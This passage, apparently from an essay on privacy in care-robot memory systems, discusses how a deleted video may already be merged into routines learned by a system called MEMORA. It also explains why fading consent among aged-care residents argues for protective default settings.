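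Deletion is also harder in a system that learns habits. If the resident deletes one video of herself taking a sleeping pill, *MEMORA* may already have combined it with other videos into a routine. *MEMORA* links each routine to the episodes it came from, so a designer could use those links to find and recalculate whatever depended on the deleted video. Alqithami's design has similar links and uses them to remove or rewrite summaries after a deletion.

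Consent is least reliable in the homes where a care robot would be most useful. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that changes in a resident's mental abilities, rotating staff and visiting relatives make it harder to maintain consent. A resident who agreed to the robot in March may not remember in October that it records anything. The robot's default settings therefore have to protect her even if she never opens the list of memories or asks for a deletion.
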